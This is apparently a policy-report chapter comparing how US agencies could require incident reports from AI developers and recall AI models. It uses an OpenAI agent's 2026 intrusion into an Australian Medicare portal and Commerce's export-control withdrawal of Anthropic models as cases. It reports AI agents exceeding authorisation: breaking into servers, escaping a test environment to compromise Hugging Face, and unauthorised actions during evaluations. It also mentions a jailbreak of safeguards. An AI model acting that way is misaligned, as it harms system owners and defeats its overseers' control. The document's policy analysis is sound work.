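NHTSA has been able to apply the 1966 Safety Act to driving software because five conditions hold. The Act covers the whole vehicle, whatever controls it. Crashes are visible. Every car has a manufacturer that NHTSA can name in an order. The legal test for a defect is broad enough to fit software. The manufacturer can usually send a remedy to every car it has sold. Other kinds of AI meet some of these conditions, and when one is missing, the agency loses the tool that depends on it.

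| | Driving software | AI medical devices | General-purpose models and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute covering the product | Safety Act | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | None at federal level |
| Visible event | Crash | Injury or malfunction, if someone connects it with the software | Often only an entry in a company's logs |
| Responsible company | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Model developer, app maker and customer may share responsibility |
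| Standard for a fault | Unreasonable risk to safety | Performance at a stated medical use | None for the model itself |
| Remedy for every unit | Remote update | Update, repair or removal | Possible for hosted models, impossible for downloaded ones |

The missing standard may be the hardest of these gaps to fill. NHTSA decides whether a product is defective by counting its failures in normal operation, but a general-purpose model has no single normal operation, since the same model may draft a wedding speech, write software and answer a medical question. An error rate of one in a hundred that hardly matters for wedding speeches could be intolerable for medical questions.

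Responsibility is also harder to assign for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU's AI Act assumes products with fairly stable risks and companies with clearly separate roles. Agents fit neither assumption well. Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent deletes a week of appointments. The clinic chose the agent's permissions, a start-up built it and a third company trained the underlying model. Perhaps none of them has a full record of what went wrong.

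### The FDA and AI medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to having all five features. Under its statute, whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use, so a program that diagnoses disease counts even if it has no hardware. Most devices above the lowest risk class need the FDA's permission before sale, whereas carmakers certify their own vehicles.

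In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. An assistant photographs the patient's retinas, and the software recommends a visit to a specialist or another test in a year. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it flagged 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 89.5% of the rest.

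NHTSA has never had performance figures for driving comparable to those the FDA has for IDx-DR, which screens patients for a diabetic eye disease. If a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease, IDx-DR should miss about 25 of them and unnecessarily refer about 84 of the others to a specialist. If it started to miss 60, the manufacturer and the FDA could see that it had fallen below its tested performance.

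Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer has 30 days to report that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody but would probably cause such harm if it happened again, so the FDA's rule covers near misses that NHTSA's crash order leaves out. The deadline shortens to five working days when the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. But an error can't be reported until someone notices it, and a clinic that wrongly sends a patient home may not find out for years.

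Companies start most device recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one if serious harm or death is reasonably likely. Lee and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 authorised AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so authorisation does not catch every fault.

The FDA also has a tool for routine software updates, the kind of change that caused Waymo's school bus fault. A manufacturer can seek approval for a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the plan is approved, changes within it need no new application. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022, three months after the agency concluded from a pilot programme that a new approach to fast-changing software would require legislation. This counts against the sufficiency view, because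 the FDA already had the strongest powers of the existing agencies and still needed new ones.

Congress has also narrowed the FDA's authority over software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded wellness apps from the definition of a device, along with some tools whose reasoning doctors can check themselves. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance so that it would regulate fewer products of both kinds. Even before that revision, hospitals used some software that the FDA had not reviewed. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, tested a widely used sepsis prediction model that the FDA had not cleared and found that it missed 67% of patients who developed sepsis.

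By mid-2025 the FDA listed more than 1,200 authorised AI devices, most of them for medical imaging. The list leaves out the chatbots that many people consult about their health. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that by May 2026 the FDA had approved no chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder, and that consumers were using general-purpose systems as health tools by default. A developer that does not market its chatbot for medical use can argue that it has no medical purpose, even if many users describe their symptoms to it.

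### The FTC's case against Rite Aid and its chatbot orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers far more companies than the FDA but has weaker tools. It can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, and unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

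The FTC used the unfairness test against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. Between 2012 and 2020 the company ran facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier theft. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid used poor-quality images and did not test the system's accuracy or track false matches. In one five-day period, a single image triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops. Staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an eleven-year-old girl.

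In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to an FTC order that barred it from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also had to delete the images and any models built from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The FTC treated the failure to test and monitor the system as unfair in itself, so it did not need to find the technical fault or set an acceptable error rate. That approach could work for many AI products whose errors nobody can fully explain. But the order came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system, and it did not bind the companies that had supplied the software. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, only for breaking an order or a rule.

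The FTC can also demand information from companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested for harm to children before and after release, how they made money from users' attention and how they enforced age limits. Unlike NHTSA's crash reporting requirement, these orders did not need White House approval, because they went to fewer than ten companies.

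Such studies take a long time. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. A chatbot study that took as long would describe models that the companies had since replaced several times.

Both powers remain in force. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test found it was 53% accurate. False advertising is the easiest kind of AI case to bring, because the commission can test the product against the company's own claim. But in December of that year the commission set aside an earlier order about an AI writing tool.

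### What falls between the agencies

Neither the FDA nor the FTC can oversee a model capable of breaking into computer systems until someone uses it, because the FDA has no medical device to review and the FTC has no practice affecting consumers to examine.

Testing can also cause incidents before a product has any customers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents acting without authorization against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

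A single AI agent can also do work that falls under several agencies. If an agent reads a patient's test results, orders medicine and pays from a bank account, the FDA, the FTC and a banking regulator may each have authority over part of the task. If the agent misread a result, it could order and pay for the wrong medicine, and no agency would be able to demand the whole record.

The United States is not unusual in relying on agencies whose mandates predate general-purpose AI models. Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and nineteen countries that have no frontier developer, and found that four in five of the bodies overseeing AI there had such mandates. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 addressed what people do with AI and only 24 addressed what a system is capable of. A government can test for a capability before a system is released, but it has to wait for misuse to happen.

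### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts presented to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

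The agent made the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface. It read parts of internal program files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

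OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because of another breach. In July, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, the company reported that a model had escaped its test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI then reviewed billions of earlier agent runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August.

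OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about the breach on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had waited to notify the agency because it wanted to finish investigating and provide a detailed account (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). The company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised for the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

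No American agency was clearly responsible. The agent was looking for health data, but it was not a medical device. The FTC would have had a weak case for unfairness because there was no sign that a consumer had lost money or privacy. The main federal law against computer intrusion covers intentional access, and OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional. Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence that could make a company liable without proof that anyone meant to break in, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

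### Incident duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and loss of control over a model, but only when either results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls.

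*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that the deception clause is the only one that applies without confirmed harm. The clause is narrow because the deception must also demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent got past the controls of a foreign government agency, but it injured nobody and did not come close to causing a catastrophe. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report the breach under SB 53.

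New York's RAISE Act, which will apply from 2027, shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours. It would probably not have covered the breach either, because its final version adopts California's definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). An earlier version tied incidents to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

The EU's AI Act has the most developed rules for reporting incidents. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within 10 and other serious incidents within 15. However, the EU has postponed the Act's main obligations for those systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase that Schwab and colleagues criticise because it sets no deadline.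 The Act's definition of a serious incident also mostly requires harm to have occurred, and the breach had no obvious connection with Europe.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Act requires companies to report near misses. The reports that authorities do receive are of limited use to outsiders because neither law requires them to be published.

### A reporting order for AI agents

An order modelled on NHTSA's could cover incidents like the Medicare breach. Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce a reporting duty unless it has an addressee, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, only three had both a deadline and a consequence.

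They also say that when governments borrow a reporting channel from another field, the channel keeps its old trigger for reports, so an AI failure may go unreported if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. South Korea's general AI statute, for instance, has no channel for reporting serious incidents, and the country's only such channel comes from voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Israel avoided part of the problem by telling businesses to report suspicions involving generative AI through its existing money-laundering channel. An American order could likewise use an existing agency but would need a trigger written for AI agents.

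| Term | A possible version for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Who reports | The company running the agent, and the model's developer if it learns of the event |
| Serious event | An agent gets past an access control on someone else's system, damages data there, disables its own monitoring, or contributes to a death, hospital treatment or major financial loss |
| Near miss | An agent attempts one of these actions and a safeguard stops it |
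| Trigger | Notice from any source, including the company's own logs, which it must search within 30 days |
| Deadline | 24 hours if the danger is continuing, five days for other serious events, monthly totals for near misses |
| Fields | Model version, internal or public use, task, permissions, systems affected, sequence of actions, date and means of discovery, remedy |
| Others to notify | The owner of the affected system, through a staffed security contact |

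The definition of a reportable event would need the most care. Agents visit enormous numbers of websites, and some sites ask automated visitors to keep out but do nothing to stop them. If ignoring such a request counted, reports of incidents as minor as a scraped bumper would overwhelm the agency. Counting only cases in which an agent gets past an access control would exclude those incidents and still cover the Medicare breach, in which the agent ran instructions on a government server.

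The 30-day search addresses a weakness in the crash order, under which Ford had nothing to report until it learned of a fatal crash from social media. Companies that run agents on their own servers can search their records automatically. Searching the records of customers' agents raises privacy concerns, because they may contain medical or legal documents. The order for AI agents could limit the search to security events and require human review only when software flags one. The search would still miss agents that run entirely on a customer's computer.

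The 24-hour deadline would apply when a delay could make it too late to prevent harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* proposes three conditions for alerting others before harm occurs: little time to intervene, a high probability of severe and irreversible harm, and no single organisation that can see both the risk and its consequences. An agent that still has access to a hospital network could meet all three, but an intrusion into a statistics portal would not if it had already ended, so five days would be enough.

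A count of near misses can't be turned into a rate without a measure of total use, which the crash data lack. Companies should therefore report the number of agent runs, with separate totals for agents with and without internet access.

Counting incidents without that information can mislead badly. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public incident database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of cases behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries summarised large numbers of conversations. The researchers recommend deciding in advance what to measure, including who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which event to count and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately, and do not classify the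 trend if the evidence is too weak.

### How the order would have changed the Medicare case

OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the breach. The company took about 55 days to document the breach, which it did on 12 August, and another 29 to send the email. A five-day deadline running from 12 August would have required a report by 17 August, 24 days before the actual notice. The order, like NHTSA's, would require a first report before the facts were certain, so OpenAI could not have waited to complete its investigation.

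The duty to search logs would have saved more time. If OpenAI had found the intrusion at the end of the 30 days, on 18 July, its report would have been due on 23 July, 49 days before it wrote to Australia. This assumes the search would have found the intrusion. OpenAI found the breach only in a special review prompted by another incident, so its routine monitoring had probably missed it. The agent's failed attempt on the health institute would also have appeared in the monthly total of near misses, though one failed attempt probably wouldn't have alarmed anyone.

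Services Australia needed to hear about the hole in the Medicare portal directly, because a report to an American agency would not have closed it. Sending the email to a staffed contact would have avoided the 36 hours it sat unread. Australia could also have moved faster after reading it. No American order can make a foreign agency respond faster, though a standard form marked as an AI intrusion report might have stood out from ordinary tip-offs.

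Australia has decided to legislate. On 10 November its government announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, with independent evaluation of models, rapid incident notification and significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach, including one to consider requiring time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents.

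### Who could issue the order in the United States

The FTC has the best legal basis for requiring reports from AI companies. Its statute lets it require companies, "by general or special orders", to file reports or answer specific questions. The wording is close to that of the provision behind NHTSA's crash-reporting order. Under its companion chatbot orders, companies had to provide information only once, but the FTC has also used the power to require regular reports. In the 1970s it required annual financial data from hundreds of large manufacturers, and a federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1978.

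An order triggered by incidents would be new, and a company could challenge it. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's demand for reports but said that an inquiry must fall within the agency's authority and seek reasonably relevant information. Reports on chatbots that harm children would easily meet that standard. The FTC would have more trouble explaining why a break-in at a foreign government's website concerned American consumers. It could argue that the public would soon be using the same agents or later versions of them, and that incidents in testing show whether a company's safety claims are true.

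Enforcement would be weak. The penalty for failing to file an FTC report is under $1,000 a day, a small fraction of the maximum for a missing crash report, although the FTC can also ask a court to compel an answer. An order covering ten or more companies would need White House approval. The FTC has no authority over banks and only limited authority over non-profit organisations, so its orders would not reach some organisations that run agents.

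Other agencies have even less authority to require reports. The FDA can require them only about medical products. The Commerce Department's CAISI has relevant expertise but no power to compel reports. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report on their largest models, but his successor revoked the order. Federal departments could require reports in their contracts with AI suppliers. This would be simple and fairly quick, but it would bind only companies that choose to sell to the government.

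### What a recall would mean for a model

The FTC could collect reports under such an order, but it has no general power to recall a faulty model. Whether a recall could work depends on where the model runs.

A developer can change a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, for every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, and users got the previous version back without installing anything. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after the Commerce Department applied export controls, which showed that a government can also bring about a rapid shutdown.

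Such a recall can disrupt products that depend on the model. A hospital may have tested its software with one version of the model, and a replacement could fix a dangerous answer while making other answers worse. An agency would need to specify the behaviour that must stop and require tests of both the fix and the model's performance on unrelated tasks. It might also have to let some customers keep the old version briefly under supervision, which would leave some of the risk in place.

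A developer that has published a model's weights for download cannot effectively recall them. It can remove the original file, publish a safer version and ask hosting sites to delete copies, but it cannot alter the copies on other people's computers and often does not know who has them. A carmaker can at least write to registered owners. A warning would still help with an accidental fault, because most users would want the corrected version. But if the problem is a dangerous capability, the users who pose the greatest risk would be the least likely to give it up. The FTC could require deletion in the Rite Aid order because it was dealing with an identifiable company and its partners.

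Oversight of downloadable models therefore has to come mostly before release. The FDA has the authority to review medical devices before they are sold, but no federal statute gives any agency a general power to approve AI models.

### Evidence that sector powers are enough

Researchers could test the view that existing powers are sufficient on a list of incidents compiled for another purpose. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. For each severe American case, researchers could record which agency had authority over a company able to fix the fault, when the agency learned of the fault and whether it obtained a remedy. If agencies had authority in nearly all of these cases and got most of the faults fixed within months, existing powers would be adequate for the harms that become public. The database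 relies largely on news reports, so researchers would also have to include incidents that developers disclosed later.

They should also check whether remedies reach the underlying model. Suppose the FDA makes a company correct a medical product whose fault comes from a general-purpose model that tutoring and banking services also use. If the developer then fixes the model, the FDA's action has protected users of those services too. If the banking regulator has to discover the same fault a year later, the agencies are correcting individual products without fixing the cause.

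A reporting order would provide better evidence than either exercise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that reports of harm could help existing regulators act on the risks the reports uncover, and that reviewing those regulators' powers could show where they need new ones. After a year of reports on AI agents, the FTC could publish the number of serious incidents that no agency had the power to correct. If there were very few, even as companies gave agents more work, the case for relying on sector powers would be strong. Several incidents like the Medicare breach would count strongly against relying on those powers, even if every medical device and consumer product had performed well.

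## How the US government controlled frontier model releases in 2026

No federal agency has a general power to recall AI models, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department caused two to be withdrawn worldwide within a day. It used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries.

### Early access under Executive Order 14409

The government's main concern was hacking. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Officials wanted the people who defend hospitals, banks and utilities to have such models before attackers did. In May the president nearly signed an order with a ninety-day review period, but he pulled it over concerns that the delay would hurt American companies competing with China, according to Ferren's *Assessing Trump's executive order on AI oversight*.

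The president signed Executive Order 14409, with a shorter period, on 2 June. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Public release may come weeks after that, although news reports often wrongly describe the period as 30 days before public release.

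The tests cover only hacking, so the order would not catch a model whose main danger was helping someone make a biological weapon. Under section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The letter of 12 June

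Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic put Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, on general sale and limited Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

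Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details.

Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans.

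### How an export rule became a domestic withdrawal order

American export law covers some transfers that never cross a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a visiting colleague from France, the law can treat this as an export to France, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

Commerce can also send one company a private letter, known as an "is informed" letter, requiring it to get a licence for a particular product. Just Security reports that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

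Lutnick's letter combined the two devices. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the main regulation he cited concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, including China and Russia, but he applied the ban to foreign nationals of every country. The essay also questions whether someone who only sends prompts to a hosted model has received an export.

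A chipmaker can obey such a letter by refusing orders from abroad, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a chatbot user's nationality. The ban applied to a Brazilian tourist in Boston but not to her American host. Because every mistake carried penalties, the only safe course was to cut off both. The ban also covered the company's own foreign employees.

The American withdrawal therefore depended on Anthropic lacking records of its users' citizenship. A company that had checked passports could have kept serving Americans. If developers start checking, a similar letter will have much less effect in the United States, but users will have to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot.

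### Officials' account of the risk and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that the models could end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what those users might do with the models.

Other officials emphasised Anthropic's behaviour. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, wrote that a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed controls when he refused. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls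 on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness".

A weakness in Fable's safeguards does not obviously explain why the letter also covered Mythos, which was not on general sale. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. If officials had good evidence of that, their case was much stronger than the jailbreak alone would make it, but they have not published any.

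Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few simple, known vulnerabilities. It said nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that new releases of frontier models would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every company. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

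After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

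The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company initially dismissed the report as "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter and said it had earlier revoked access to Mythos in a case involving a global telecoms company, without any threat of export controls.

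Anthropic's comparison is the most detailed public technical evidence, and it suggests that Amazon's finding was minor. But it comes from the company under investigation and covers only that finding, not the reported access to Mythos. Even if this bypass was harmless, officials could have been right to worry about a slow response, because the next bypass might cause harm.

### How the restrictions ended

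Lutnick partly reversed the ban on 26 June. In a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Anthropic therefore had to know only which organisation it was serving, and did not have to check each user's nationality. Fable remained barred. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

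On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers export controls. Fable was publicly available again on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic removed it.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

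Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, and to supply computing power for government research. Some of these commitments extended existing work.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day as Lutnick's second letter. It limited the first release to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and told the government which ones. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its restrictions as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI still said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. The Center for American Progress quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch.

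### What the restrictions achieved

The government acted quickly. Anthropic withdrew Fable three days after its release, whereas Waymo's school bus recall took 79 days. Commerce did not have to go to court or wait for someone to be harmed.

Under pressure from the ban, Anthropic also built a classifier to block the behaviour that Amazon had found. Anthropic regarded that behaviour as routine defensive work, so without the ban it would probably not have built the classifier, at least not within three weeks. But if other models could do the same work, blocking it in Fable did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, Commerce's testing body, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the classifier modestly improved a system that the department's experts already rated highly.

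The promises of early access for government testers may matter more than the classifier. If testers find a serious bypass before a model goes on sale, the developer can fix it without cutting off customers. Outsiders will find this benefit hard to measure because Anthropic was already working with the government on testing before release.

Much of the harm fell on users. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, who lost access without warning. Axios reported that losing the models also weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Legion LegalTech, which builds AI software for litigators, sued over the directive on 23 June. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), by the company's founder, later supported a separate lawsuit seeking the government's rules.

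Fable had been out for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models remained available. The disruption would have been worse if Fable had been on sale for a year. The fix also had a lasting drawback, because the new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. *Fable's return and fallout* records complaints from some users that the model performed worse after it came back, but these do not establish the cause. The delay to GPT-5.6 was less disruptive because the people waiting for it did not lose anything they were already using.

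### Why the method would not work on open weights

Commerce could make Fable unavailable because Anthropic controlled access to it. Developers lose that control once they publish a model's weights. A Harvard Law Review essay notes that the export rules also contain an exception for software that is already widely available, but says that obtaining a model's weights probably counts as receiving technology. Commerce therefore has its clearest legal argument for models with published weights, which it can do the least to control after release.

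A letter to an American company also does not affect foreign developers such as Moonshot AI, which makes its leading models available for download. A foreign intelligence service that lost access to Fable could have used Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 to find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, though perhaps not for harder work. The controls are most useful while American companies offer abilities that nobody else does, and that advantage may last only months.

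The framework that officials later wrote under the June order may have the same gap. It covers models whose developers "don't release their code to the public", according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). If that is right, a company could avoid review by publishing its model.

### Comparison with a vehicle recall

| Step | Vehicle recall | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
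|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A safety defect that the company or NHTSA identifies | A report of a jailbreak and fear of foreign military use | A government request before launch, with no announced fault |
| Evidence | Incidents, tests and the company's answers to questions | Verbal evidence to the company, and an unpublished evaluation | An unpublished government review |
| Public record | A defect report and recall documents | A leaked letter, officials' remarks and the company's posts | The company's announcement |
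| Remedy | A free repair, usually while cars stay on the road | Withdrawal, then a new classifier | A limited release |
| Closure | Reports on completed repairs, with a recall query if the fault returns | Lutnick withdrew the controls after an unpublished evaluation | Reported approval for a broad launch |

The greatest difference is that NHTSA has to build its case before it can force a recall, whereas Commerce had the models withdrawn first and then examined the safeguards with Anthropic. In this respect, Commerce acted more like California's Department of Motor Vehicles did with Cruise. That approach makes sense when a delay could allow irreversible harm, but it makes a mistaken decision more harmful.

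California publicly explained why it had suspended Cruise, and a vehicle recall puts both the fault and the fix on the public record. Commerce instead sent a private letter. Anthropic learned of the alleged jailbreak from conversations and from a report it believed was the basis for the order, and it could hardly design a remedy until it knew what the fault was.

Commerce and Anthropic had no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity comparable to NHTSA's ranking of suspected faults. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first point. Commerce might disagree, but both sides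 would be using the same measure.

The June restrictions also have no equivalent of a recall query. Officials may still be checking Fable's safeguards privately, but they have not announced what would count as a failed remedy, and outsiders cannot tell whether a new bypass of those safeguards would lead to another ban or only a phone call.

The limited launch of GPT-5.6 was closer to the FDA's review of medical devices before sale than to a recall, because OpenAI had not yet released the model and nobody had announced a fault in it. One difference is that the FDA publishes what it expects applicants to show.

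### Officials who want export controls as a lasting threat

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the June action before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). BIS had not sent the letter to other departments for review, and Kessler said the law did not require it to. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary order, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

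In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, went further and agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). He cited past limits on encryption exports and said the government had other means too, including the Justice Department. He also said Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model.

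The threat appears to work. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, and a company that has seen a rival lose its best product in an afternoon has good reason to cooperate with officials. If the threat is credible, officials may also seldom have to carry it out.

But companies respond best to a threat when they know what will trigger it. A developer that does not know which jailbreaks would justify a ban may delay useful models unnecessarily, or may focus only on whatever officials mentioned last. The encryption precedent is also mixed, because the United States relaxed most of its limits on encryption around 2000, after strong encryption had become widely available abroad.

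Michael's views matter because he is now a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", responsible for relations with the labs and for how they report incidents. The president announced the task force on 4 October under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. A company may hesitate to report a near miss to an official who has said he might use export controls against it. NHTSA also collects reports and enforces the law, but it publishes what companies must report and the penalties for failing to.

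### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. An official acknowledged that the document was not classified. Selected AI companies have received it, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The non-profit filed the complaint on 1 September to obtain the text and related records under the Freedom of Information Act.

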